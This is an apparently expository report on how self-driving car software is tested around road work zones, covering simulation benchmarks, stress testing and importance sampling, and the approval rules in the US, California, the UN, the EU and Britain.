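nuPlan normally lets a car use any lane on the map. That is a bad rule for a work zone, because a closed lane is still on the map. With channel-sensitive scoring, the car may use only the stretches of lane close to the route the human driver took, which stands in for the channel that the cones mark out.

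Hybrid Pluto left the permitted area in 1.2 per cent of scenarios under the normal rule and in 17.8 per cent under the channel-sensitive one. So in about one scenario in six, it used a mapped lane that the human driver had not used. Some of those lanes were presumably closed, and entering a closed lane is the mistake Waymo's cars made on freeways in 2026. Others may have been open, in which case the planner lost points for driving correctly. A fairer score would allow every lane that the cones leave open, but someone would first have to identify those lanes in 2,201 scenes.

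The learned planners failed in different ways. PlanTF hardly moved, so it collided in only 4 per cent of scenarios. Diffusion Planner was much more aggressive and collided in 52 per cent. Its collision rate fell to 39 per cent when the other vehicles could react, so some of the crashes happened because a recorded car couldn't brake.

PDM-Closed collided in just 2 per cent of scenarios and came second overall, although it can't change lanes, which is a serious defect when a car approaches a taper. It could still score this well because many of the 15-second scenarios probably need no lane change, and a cautious car can earn a lot of points in those. An average of 53 could mean mediocre driving everywhere, or good driving on straight sections and failure at nearly every closure.

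### Why an empty road hardly helps

To see whether traffic was the main problem, Ghosh and colleagues removed every moving vehicle and pedestrian, leaving the map, the cones and the other stationary objects. Hybrid Pluto gained 4.7 points and PDM-Closed 3.4. Diffusion Planner gained the most, at 8.2 points, but still collided with stationary objects in 36 per cent of scenarios. The learned version of Pluto did slightly worse without traffic.

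The researchers conclude that the layout is the main difficulty, which fits how the planners work. Both versions of Pluto receive the centre lines of the mapped lanes as a guide, and PDM-Closed follows such lines. On an ordinary road this keeps a car in its lane, but at a taper the centre line runs straight into the closure. Removing the traffic makes it easier to merge, but the centre line still leads the planner into the closed lane.

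Errors in the reconstruction could also keep scores low on an empty road, but they can't explain most of the loss, because the human route scored above 90 in every scenario here. However, replaying that route only checks the objects near it, so a cone that Dash2Sim misplaced elsewhere could still block a planner that tried a different route.

Training on work zones from just one city improved PlanTF's score on the full set of cities, and adding more cities to the training data improved it further. With all 17, PlanTF scored about the same as Diffusion Planner's 24 points, less than half of what PDM-Closed scored without any training.

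The planners are given the location of everything, so the test can't reveal a failure to detect a cone or read a sign, such as the ramp signs that Waymo's cars missed in Phoenix. The simulated traffic is also unrealistic, because the reacting vehicles follow lane centre lines and don't obey flaggers.

### Driving from camera images

Sahu and colleagues tested planning and perception together, using 76 work-zone layouts in the CARLA simulator. They ran each layout once in clear weather, once in fog and once in a storm, for 228 routes in total. Their own model, BF++, traces the edges of the work zone and the lanes and proposes a path between them. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or other infraction.

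| Model | Driving score | Routes completed without fault | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF++ (camera and lidar) | 64.5 | 76 (33%) | 47 |
| SimLingo | 60.5 | 87 (38%) | 71 |
| TransFuser++ | 26.0 | 3 (1%) | 261 |

BF++ had the best driving score, but SimLingo completed more routes perfectly. Which model is better also depends on the work zone's layout. In an earlier analysis of 208 routes, BF++ did better where the car had to merge, follow a detour and return, with 32 perfect runs to SimLingo's 22. On 85 routes with a plain lane change or merge, SimLingo had 34 perfect runs and BF++ had 17.

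Sahu and colleagues rightly treated the three weather versions of a layout as one cluster instead of three independent trials. On that basis, BF++'s 5-point lead had a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3 to 13, so it could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven, because BF++ had a separate lidar-based system to control its speed, while SimLingo used its own controls and had not been trained on these work zones.

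BF++ was much worse in towns it had not trained in. Its score for finding work-zone edges fell from 0.72 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed edges and false ones. In one unfamiliar town, lowering the confidence required to report an edge raised the score from 0.08 to 0.36. This means the model had often detected edges there, but with too little confidence to report them.

Xie and colleagues found a similar problem in moving from simulation to a real road. They trained two path-predicting models on simulated work zones, on recordings of their German motorway site, or on both. On the real recordings, models trained only on simulated work zones were wrong by 7 to 9 metres, compared with less than a metre for those trained on the real site. Training on both worked best, and cut the collision rate by 18 to 45 per cent compared with real data alone.

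The models' good results on real data may partly reflect familiarity with the site. Xie and colleagues kept each short sequence entirely in training or entirely in testing, but all the sequences came from one 6 to 7 kilometre stretch of roadworks, so a model could do well by learning that site's barriers and crossovers. In a separate closed-loop test over 85 simulated routes, the two models scored 0.65 and 0.63, and the researchers sensibly declined to rank them on a single run.

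### Familiar routes and altered ones

When BF++ does worse in a new town, it is hard to tell why, because the roads, buildings and work zones have all changed. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) avoids this problem by testing models on 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. One route in each pair has a standard scenario of the kind the models trained on, and the other has the same road, starting points, traffic and goal, but with one unusual change. The altered routes cover 17 new classes of scenario.

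According to *BLUE* (2026), which uses the benchmark, some changes should make no difference to a good driver, such as an irrelevant change in how the scene looks. Others introduce obstacles with an unfamiliar appearance or layout, animals that cross the road, or a road that is completely blocked, where the right response is to stop. The measure is

change = 100 × (altered score − familiar score) / familiar score.

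If a model succeeds on 90 per cent of familiar routes and 72 per cent of altered ones, its success rate has fallen by 20 per cent in relative terms. A model that had learned to go around obstacles should do almost as well when it meets a new kind. A large fall suggests that the model had instead learned what to do in particular scenes. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven recent models and found strong signs of such shortcuts. The models also lacked a safe fallback for situations they couldn't handle.

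The percentage change can mislead when the scores aren't shown with it. A model whose score falls from 20 per cent to 19 has a change of only −5 per cent, but it drives far worse than the one that fell to 72. Because CARLA's results vary between runs, a failure on one altered route doesn't prove that the alteration caused it, and the average over 100 pairs is more trustworthy.

The same design would suit work zones. Testers could run a model through a taper of ordinary cones, then replace the cones with water-filled barriers, changing nothing else.

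### Would a better score mean better driving on the road?

Neither of SimLingo's results is enough on its own to predict how it would behave at a real work zone. It failed in more scenarios than any other model when Liao and colleagues tested it on photographs, but it completed the most routes perfectly when Sahu and colleagues tested it in the CARLA simulator. Its developers trained it in CARLA, so the simulator's images resembled its training data and the photographs did not.

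Nearly all these benchmarks report collision rates, which would also have missed Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes because none led to a collision. Channel-sensitive scoring would probably have caught most of these entries.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether differences between planners on ROADWork4D predict differences on the road. Checking this would require planners that have both benchmark scores and records of driving through real work zones, and the five they tested have only benchmark scores. Robotaxi companies have the driving records, but they haven't published results for their own software on any of these work-zone benchmarks.

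## How can simulation find failures too rare to meet in testing?

Simulation can find rare failures because testers choose what the simulated car meets. A fleet might go months without meeting a taper with a missing cone at dusk, beside a driver who won't make room, but a simulator can run that scene a thousand times in a day. Testers may want to find failures for engineers to correct, in which case any realistic failure is useful. They may also want to estimate how often the car would fail on the road, which requires keeping track of how much more dangerous they have made the simulation than real driving.

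### Searching for a failure

In *search-based testing*, a program runs a scenario and scores how close the car came to failing. It then changes the scenario slightly and runs it again, keeping the changes that brought the car closer to failure.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches a simulation for the most probable failure, and can change the scenario while it is running. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method from work on aircraft collision avoidance. A program called the solver controls whatever would otherwise be left to chance, such as a pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. At each step, the solver sets these values, and the simulator moves the scene forward and returns whether the car has failed and how unusual the values were.

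At a cone taper, the solver could set the lighting and the size of the widest gap between cones before each run, then control another car in the next lane during the run. The penalties in these invented runs follow Koren and colleagues' scheme. The solver loses 10,000 points for a run without a failure, plus 1,000 for every metre between the self-driving car and the closed lane. Unusual conditions add a small penalty.

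| Run | Widest gap | Light | Car in next lane | Distance from closed lane | Penalty for no failure | Penalty for unusual conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 ft | Noon | Steady | 1.5 m | 11,500 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 ft | Noon | Slows alongside | 0.9 m | 10,900 | 12 |
| 3 | 110 ft | Dusk | Slows alongside | 0.2 m | 10,200 | 22 |
| 4 | 130 ft | Low sun | Brakes hard twice | Enters it | 0 | 60 |
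| 5 | 115 ft | Dusk | Slows alongside | Enters it | 0 | 24 |

Runs 2 and 3 don't fail, but the falling penalty steers the solver towards wider gaps and worse light. Run 4 fails, which removes the large penalty. After that, only the last column matters, so the solver moves on to run 5, which fails under less unusual conditions.

Koren and colleagues tested two ways of searching for collisions in a simulation of a car approaching a crosswalk. One was reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which choices earn a high reward. It found likelier collisions than the other method, a tree search, and needed fewer simulation steps. The car followed a simple driving formula that ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, and the search for collisions exploited this weakness.

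The score helps only when the car approaches failure gradually. If the software follows the cones perfectly with a 100-foot gap but stops treating them as a line at 101 feet, the earlier scores don't show that failure is near, and the solver has to find it by chance.

Searches also find many failures that are of little use. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to produce collisions that no car could have avoided, and to find the same few types repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and found a wider range of failures. *Dynasto* (2026) uses a safe-distance rule to favour collisions in which the other vehicle behaved plausibly. Counting failures can also mislead. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 generated scenarios,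 of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those 4 only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

### A truck that passed 2,000 runs

Until recently, researchers had tried these searches almost entirely on simple driving software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the trucking company Torc Robotics, applied them to a commercial truck's planner. In their main scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and errors in the truck's perception shift that vehicle's apparent position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, which took 26 hours, the truck never hit the other vehicle. With a simple driving formula in control, 40 per cent of comparable runs ended in a crash. By the zero-failure bound, the probability that the commercial planner fails under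 those conditions is below about 0.15 per cent, but the runs produced no failures for engineers to correct.

The researchers then trained adaptive stress testing for 1,000 runs and used it for 300 more. The truck crashed in 94.6 per cent of those 300, which measures how well the search caused crashes, not how likely the truck is to fail. Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the error patterns that brought the vehicles closest together, draws new patterns from it and repeats. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and resulted from much more probable errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough. The other five point to a fault in the planner, which is a good result even counting the 1,000 training runs, since 2,000 ordinary runs had produced no collisions.

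Warner and colleagues extracted a few typical error patterns from the stress-testing failures. Replaying these patterns reproduced the collision in every scenario they tried, so engineers have specific errors to diagnose.

The errors came from an assumed model. At 50 metres, for example, the vehicle's apparent position along the road varied with a standard deviation of two metres. Warner and colleagues treat the model as an upper limit on the errors a sensor system may make, so a better system should be at least as safe. But the model only changes where a vehicle appears to be and never simulates a failure to detect it. A similar test at a taper would change the apparent positions of cones but would not include cones that the software misses.

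### Turning failures into a probability

Let f(x) be how often concrete scenario x occurs on the road, and q(x) how often the testers choose to run it. The failure probability is the sum of f(x) over all the scenarios in which the car fails. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

failure probability = sum of q(x) × f(x)/q(x), over the scenarios that fail.

So if testers draw n scenarios from q instead of f, they can calculate

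estimate = (1/n) × sum of f(x)/q(x), over the runs that failed.

This method is called *importance sampling*, and f(x)/q(x) is the run's weight. If the testers ran a scenario a thousand times too often, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose 1 taper in 10,000 has a missing cone at dusk with dense traffic alongside, and testers simulate this condition in 1 run in 10. To correct for this oversampling, each run with the condition gets a weight of 1/10,000 divided by 1/10, or 1/1,000. If 40 of 1,000 runs fail, all in this condition, the estimated failure rate is 40 × 1/1,000 ÷ 1,000, or 4 in 100,000 tapers.

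With plain sampling, the relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. An error of 10 per cent therefore requires 100 failures, or 2.5 million runs at this failure rate. Importance sampling reaches the same error in about 2,400 runs.

The reduction in runs depends on the testers having guessed correctly where the car fails. Suppose the car also fails half the time when a parked truck hides the first few cones of a taper, which happens at 1 taper in 5,000. This second fault adds 10 failures in 100,000 tapers, raising the true failure probability to 14 in 100,000. The testers don't know about it, so hidden cones appear in their runs about as rarely as on the road. In 91 per cent of 1,000-run tests, they would see no failures from this fault and would typically report about 4 in 100,000, with an apparent error of about 15 per cent.

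In the remaining tests they would see at least one such failure. Because the tests include ordinary conditions slightly less often than they occur, a single failure has a weight of 1.11 and raises the estimate to about 115 in 100,000. The method gives the right answer when averaged over many tests, but a developer runs only one and will nearly always get a precise-looking number that is less than a third of the true value. If q never includes hidden cones, even the average is too low. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states formally that q must cover the whole region where failures occur.

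Another method, *subset simulation*, splits a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. Testers might find that the car comes within a metre of the closed lane in one run in ten, that one in ten of those runs comes within half a metre, and so on. If the fourth such step is the failure itself, its estimated probability is 1 in 10,000 per run. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already use similar techniques, but that scenarios with very many variables are a serious obstacle.

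In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at Waymo (2024) tried to find failures and estimate their rate at the same time. They warn that importance sampling built around known failures is poor at finding new ones. Their method simulates a few recorded stretches of driving and predicts how the car would do in the rest. It then picks stretches that resemble many others but whose outcome is still uncertain. On 44,911 recorded stretches, it found ten times as many problems as plain sampling or ordinary importance sampling. The variance of its failure-rate estimates was 15 times smaller than with plain sampling and 6 times smaller than with importance sampling.

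### Dense reinforcement learning

A traffic scenario is a long series of moves by other road users, and a run's weight is the product of the weights of all those moves. If testers alter many of the moves, a few runs get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published by Feng, Sun and colleagues in *Nature* in 2023, describes a simulation in which nearly all the traffic behaves like human drivers. At critical moments, one vehicle may make a dangerous move, with a probability set by a trained neural network. Most moments in traffic can't lead to a crash and don't help the network learn, so the researchers removed them from its training. In one comparison, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

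The researchers first tested a simulated car on 400-metre stretches of two-lane highway. Estimating its crash rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million plain tests, but only about 91,000 with the trained traffic, which caused crashes about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the crash rate agreed with the one from plain simulation. This is a strong check of the method because the comparison drew on 234 million plain tests.

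They also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. They calculated that 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other replaced more than 20 million ordinary tests. They claim an overall speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. That figure compares two ways of testing in the same virtual traffic, so it doesn't depend on whether that traffic resembles real traffic. One variant of the training produced more and more crashes while underestimating the crash rate.

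Feng and colleagues modelled moving vehicles and the shape of the road, but not temporary changes such as cones. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), some of them from the same group, built *TeraSim*, an open simulator that can add construction zones, from a partial lane closure to a full blockage. The simulated drivers react to these closures, so queues form and vehicles change route. This makes the simulator much better for testing work zones, where problems often arise from the closure and the traffic together.

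In October 2026, the group published a fuller assessment, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, a test town in Michigan, and estimated one crash about every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A system that crashes this often hardly needs rare-event methods, since plain simulation would produce about 100 crashes in 33,000 miles.

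In simulation, the researchers found that Autoware sometimes froze in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged in, but only if the two were in a particular relative position. They reported this to the developers, who fixed it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of an intersection for a vehicle facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights.

The method can miss failures around closed lanes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that the simulator identifies dangerous moves using a model of human driving, not the car under test. If the car fails where the human model would not, for instance by steering between two cones, nothing makes the simulator run that situation more often. The resulting estimate can be low and look precise, as in the hidden-cones example.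 The test also counts only crashes, so it would miss entries into closed lanes like Waymo's.

### Scenarios from crash reports

Testers can also base simulated scenarios on failures that have already happened. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) took 2,295 crashes from NHTSA's records of vehicles with automated driving systems. They removed reports with redacted descriptions and those with movements that were hard to reproduce in the MetaDrive simulator. That left 235 crashes, nine of them in work zones.

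They sorted these into 20 groups by road type, vehicle movements, whether there was a work zone, and the wording of the report. For each group, the language model GPT-5.2 rewrote the report to suit the simulator and turned it into a concrete scenario. If the scenario didn't end in a collision, the model adjusted it to bring the vehicles closer together. Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched their group's description. One of the other three wrongly included a work zone.

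Counting the accidental one, four of the 20 scenarios had work zones. The simulated car collided in all four at the first attempt, and in none of the other 16. It often hit the cones, because it used a simple formula for following traffic that responded less to small obstacles than to vehicles. The result is therefore very weak evidence about commercial software, but it suggests that work zones deserve more than the 4 per cent of tests they would get if testers matched their share of the crash records.

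Crash records miss failures that don't end in a collision, such as Waymo's 24 entries into closed lanes in 2026. The scenarios are also only partly real. For one group, the reports contained no useful description, so GPT-5.2 made up a plausible crash. The scenarios are still suitable for finding failures, but not for estimating how often those failures happen.

### Elephants and tornadoes

A *world model* is a neural network trained mainly on video to generate what happens next in response to the car's actions. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates matching camera images and lidar data. Engineers can alter a scene by describing the change in words, by moving other road users, or by sending the car along a different route. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

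Because Genie 3 learned from a huge variety of videos, the model can generate situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way. An engineer could take one recorded work-zone taper and regenerate it at night, in rain or with a worker in the lane. However, none of the published examples shows a work zone, and Waymo gave no figures comparing the model's output with real drives.

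Sun and colleagues warned in 2025 that models of this type often got the physics and the behaviour of other road users wrong, and that the errors grew as a simulation went on. Waymo says that a more efficient version of its model can run longer scenes while staying realistic. A subtler error could be more harmful at a taper, where a network trained on thousands of tidy rows of cones may fill in a missing cone and so remove the gap the engineer wanted to test.

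A realistic scene also doesn't guarantee that the car will handle it. Waymo's February examples included a flooded cul-de-sac, and in April one of its cars drove onto a flooded road. Waymo has not said whether it had tested its software on simulated floods before then.

### Does the real car fail in the same places?

To find out whether a simulator is realistic, testers can run the same concrete scenarios in simulation and on a track, with the same software, and compare them one by one. Suppose they do this for 100 tapers:

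| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 2 | 8 |
| Passes in simulation | 8 | 82 |

The failure rate was 10 per cent in both the simulation and the real tests, and their pass/fail results agreed 84 per cent of the time. But the simulator reproduced only two of the ten real failures, and chance alone would have reproduced one on average. Comparing only the totals would have made the simulator look excellent. Testers also need to repeat each taper several times and compare measurements such as the merging distance.

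Liu and colleagues used a less demanding check, comparing their simulator's crash rate with real records. They report that their simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had already adjusted how often the simulated drivers make mistakes until the pattern of crashes matched real statistics. They also drove a real car among virtual traffic on the Mcity track, giving it the exact position of every object, and saw crashes consistent with the simulation. These runs could reveal errors in how the simulator models the car's own motion, but not in how it models sensors or traffic.

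Liu and colleagues name those two as the main gaps between simulation and road. The sensor gap is especially wide for cones, which are small, reflect headlights at night and may stand on wet, glaring asphalt. Ghosh and colleagues rebuilt work zones from dashcam videos. They argue that scenes taken from real footage look and behave more like real roads than hand-made synthetic scenes do.

Liu and colleagues' simulated drivers make mistakes by briefly failing to notice a nearby vehicle, which can produce many ordinary crashes. Real drivers in work zones also follow the wrong set of lane lines, stop to let somebody in, or swerve around a barrel that has rolled into the road. Workers are even harder to model, because a developer would need recordings of how often they step past the cones and whether they look first. Simulators usually leave out remote agents too.

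Waymo's own failures would make a particularly good test of its simulator. The company could rebuild the 24 closed-lane entries in simulation, run the software that was in the cars at the time, and count how often the simulated car enters the closed lane. If it seldom does, a perfect simulated score for the next release would be weak evidence that the new software stays out of closed lanes.

### How often does a cone go missing?

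Importance sampling also requires testers to know f, the real frequency of each condition, and an error in f makes the result wrong no matter how many simulations they run. In the earlier example, if the dangerous condition occurs at 1 taper in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the true failure probability is 20 in 100,000, not 4 in 100,000.

Measuring f takes a great deal of driving. To know the frequency of a 1-in-10,000 condition to within 10 per cent, a developer has to see it about 100 times, which means passing about a million tapers. Waymo's cars pass 10,000 work zones each day. If a tenth of those had the right kind of taper, reaching a million would take nearly three years. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) makes the same point about crashes, which are so improbable at any given moment that even extremely large datasets give noisy estimates.

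Measuring common conditions separately and multiplying their rates is a shortcut that can underestimate how often they occur together. If 1 taper in 20 is in rain, 3 in 10 are at night and 1 in 50 has a missing cone, multiplying gives 3 tapers in 10,000 with all three. But storms bring wind as well as rain, and wind knocks cones over. If 1 rainy taper in 10 has a missing cone, the true figure is 15 in 10,000, five times higher.

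Sinha and colleagues avoid these guesses by taking f directly from recorded driving, the best available source for a company with a large fleet. But the recordings cover only the roads and hours in which the cars were already driving. Waymo restricted its freeway service several times in 2026, so its records from those periods will contain fewer closures than its cars would meet in normal service.

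### What to trust a simulator with

Simulation deserves more trust for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen, because a simulated failure is easy to check. A crew can set out the same cones on a track and send the real car through ten times. If the car passes every time, the developer has lost only a day of testing. An estimated failure probability of 4 in 100,000 is much harder to check, because the car would have to drive through about 75,000 real tapers without a failure to show that the probability is no higher than that.

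Comparing two software releases in the same simulator is a reasonable compromise. If the testers misjudge how often cones are missing by a factor of five, both releases' estimates for that condition are wrong by the same factor, so the ratio between them is still right. A developer can also make the comparison before the new release carries passengers. Rerunning old scenarios with traffic queuing behind the bus might have caught Waymo's school-bus fault, which appeared after an update to the prediction software. The comparison is less reliable if the update changes how the software uses its sensors, because the simulator's images may then suit one release better than the other.

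Simulation cannot reveal a failure that depends on something missing from the simulator, such as a police traffic break. Operating the cars in service can reveal such gaps, as it did on Interstate 280. Engineers can then add the situation to the simulator and test thousands of variations, but by then someone has already faced it on the road.

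## What evidence do developers and regulators accept before release?

Regulators mostly accept a developer's own tests, together with a written argument that the car is safe enough. None of the main approval rules in the United States, Europe or Britain specifies how many cone layouts a self-driving car must get through, or how many times it must be tested on each. Developers therefore decide how much evidence about work zones is enough, and regulators often learn whether they decided correctly only after the cars are in service.

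### Approval in the United States

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve a vehicle before it goes into service. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none requires a test of whether an automated driving system can navigate a work zone. A developer that adds driving software to an ordinary car therefore does not have to certify, under these standards, how the software handles work zones.

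When something goes wrong, NHTSA relies on recalls. Its rules require the manufacturer to describe the remedy, but not to show that it works. In its letter about Waymo's flooded-road recall, NHTSA (2026) asked for "a description of the recall remedy" because the company had supplied only an interim one. Waymo described its June remedy for work zones, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. NHTSA can later investigate whether a remedy works, as it did with its query into the school-bus update, but by then the evidence comes from cars using the remedy on public roads.

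California also requires a company to get a permit before its self-driving cars can carry the public. Under rules the state adopted on 28 April 2026, the company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply (Sierra Daily News, *California Adopts Nations Most Comprehensive Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*). Each phase of testing requires at least 50,000 miles of driving for an ordinary car.

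Fifty thousand miles provides little evidence about closed freeway lanes. Waymo's cars drive two million miles a week and meet 10,000 work zones a day, or one about every 29 miles. At that rate, 50,000 miles would include roughly 1,750 work zones. If one in a hundred is a closed freeway lane, the cars would have met about 17. Even if they handled all 17 correctly, the zero-failure bound would rule out only failure probabilities above about 16 per cent.

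California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires applicants to list the common conditions in which their cars can't operate reliably, giving "construction zones", snow and fog as examples. Applicants must also describe how the cars react to those conditions. This makes a company disclose the weaknesses it knows about. But a company that believes its cars handle work zones well doesn't have to list work zones, and the rules set no test to check whether it is right.

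The applicant also certifies that it has tested its vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe. The DMV must be satisfied too and may consult outside experts, but it relies mainly on what the company submits.

Later software changes get less scrutiny. A company needs approval before it adds a new type of road, a new area or different hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. It does not need approval for software updates, even those that change how its cars interpret traffic cones.

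California's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also regulates robotaxis as a passenger service. Inside Global Tech notes that the April rules left the commission's requirements unchanged. CPUC's *Advice Letter Status Certificate* (2026) records that the commission approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan on 14 August, seven weeks before the autumn entries into closed lanes began. The additions covered children riding alone and riders' safety during disruptions, so the approval is not evidence of how the cars behave around traffic cones.

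### The UN, European and British rules

The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security software, explains how they differ. Countries write the first, a global technical regulation, into their own law and can keep self-certification. Under the second, a UN Regulation, an authority in one country approves a vehicle type and the other participating countries recognise the approval.

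The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July, and they have six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. The US delegate said in January 2026 that her government would publish the draft global regulation for public comment, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

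In the same reports, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group says that the rules rely more on the company's safety management, its written safety argument and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The law firm Sidley similarly says in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that there is no single performance figure to meet. Authorities may still demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. They also judge whether the company's simulations are credible, which matters for traffic cones because simulators reproduce them poorly. A June proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make manufacturers document what each simulator can't do.

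This flexibility is sensible for a technology that changes every few weeks, but it leaves much to each authority's judgment. One authority might want a hundred cone layouts while another might accept ten. The UN is writing guidance to make decisions more consistent, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) was still a draft when the forum adopted the rules. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

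Regulation 2022/1426 has set the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. An approval authority, or a technical service working for it, audits the manufacturer's safety management and checks its claims with tests on tracks and public roads. The regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable risk. To show that they meet this level, cars would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death, which would take 3,000 cars 500 days at 20 hours a day. Even that much driving would provide very little evidence of how the cars handle closed lanes.

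Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a careful and competent human driver as its standard. This suits work zones better than an average death rate because assessors can apply it to a particular situation. For example, where cones close off a lane, such a driver would never drive down it. But the Act leaves the tests to later regulations and guidance, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

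| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Who produces most of the test evidence | Figure given |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | In force | Manufacturer | None for automated driving |
| California | April 2026 rules in force, some parts phased in | Manufacturer | 50,000 miles per test phase |
| UN Regulation | Objection period open | Manufacturer, with checks by the authority | No single performance figure |
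| EU 2022/1426 | In force | Manufacturer, with checks by the authority | One death per 10 million hours, as an example |
| UK Act | Law since 2024, not fully implemented | For regulations to settle | None in the Act |

### The safety case

California and the UN both ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a closed freeway lane, the main claim might be that the car won't endanger the work crew. Narrower claims support it: the car recognises the closure, stays in the open lane, and slows down if it does enter the closed one. Each claim needs evidence, such as test-track results, and rests on assumptions, such as cones standing no more than 65 feet apart.

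Writing down the assumptions is the most useful part of a safety case, because a reviewer can challenge them. For example, if Waymo's April fix relied on mapped closures, Waymo would have had to state in its safety case that the map contains every closure that matters. A reviewer could have challenged that assumption without knowing anything about the software.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard written mainly by Koopman and first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an automated vehicle should address. It lists many hazards and mistakes for developers to consider, and it calls for an independent assessor. It sets no driving test or pass mark, so two companies can follow it with very different amounts of evidence about work zones.

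California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* says that a company's description of its testing may include how the tests cover "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios". It doesn't specify how to measure that coverage, so a company could answer with a count of the scenarios it wrote itself. The company must give the DMV a description of its safety case, but the deployment rules don't require it to publish one.

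Waymo has said more than most companies about how it approves software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Francesca Favarò and colleagues at the company, sets out twelve acceptance criteria covering subjects such as predicted collision risk, collision-avoidance tests, obedience to the rules of the road and whether the cars obstruct traffic. The criteria on road rules and obstruction could catch a car that enters a closed lane or gets stuck in front of one. Reviewers weigh the results for each new release before managers approve it. But the paper leaves out the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how many closed-lane entries in simulation would block a release.

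Critics such as Koopman object that the people who judge the evidence work for the company that wants to release the car. Somebody who has spent a month on a fix will notice evidence that it works more readily than evidence that it doesn't. An outside assessor is less prone to this bias, but that advantage is smaller if the company picks and pays the assessor.

Waymo's engineers know the software far better than any assessor could, and an outside review of every update would delay urgent fixes. These are reasonable objections to outside review, but outsiders could write the test and leave the engineering to Waymo, which would require much less knowledge of the software. This would address the objections better than the outside audits Waymo has commissioned for parts of its safety programme, including remote assistance. Those audits check whether a company has a sound process and follows it,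 so a company can pass one while its software still misreads traffic cones.

Companies can argue that thresholds and test scenarios are commercially valuable, and that publishing the scenarios would let developers train for them. That second risk is a good reason to keep test layouts secret until after the test. Neither argument is a good reason to withhold how many closures the cars met and how many they entered.

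California's new reporting rules won't supply those numbers. Companies must report crashes, miles, hard braking and cars that get stuck. A car that drives smoothly down a closed lane and out again fits none of these categories. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees it can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours. In *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026), Koopman says that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company and that what matters is what happens afterwards. The notices could still be valuable as an independent count of violations, like the one from the cameras on Austin's school buses, but they would include only violations that an officer sees.

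### What the DMV wants from Waymo

To return to California's freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations", according to CBS News. The DMV will then review the corrections. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the standard is "sufficient evidence" that the cars can operate safely on freeways.

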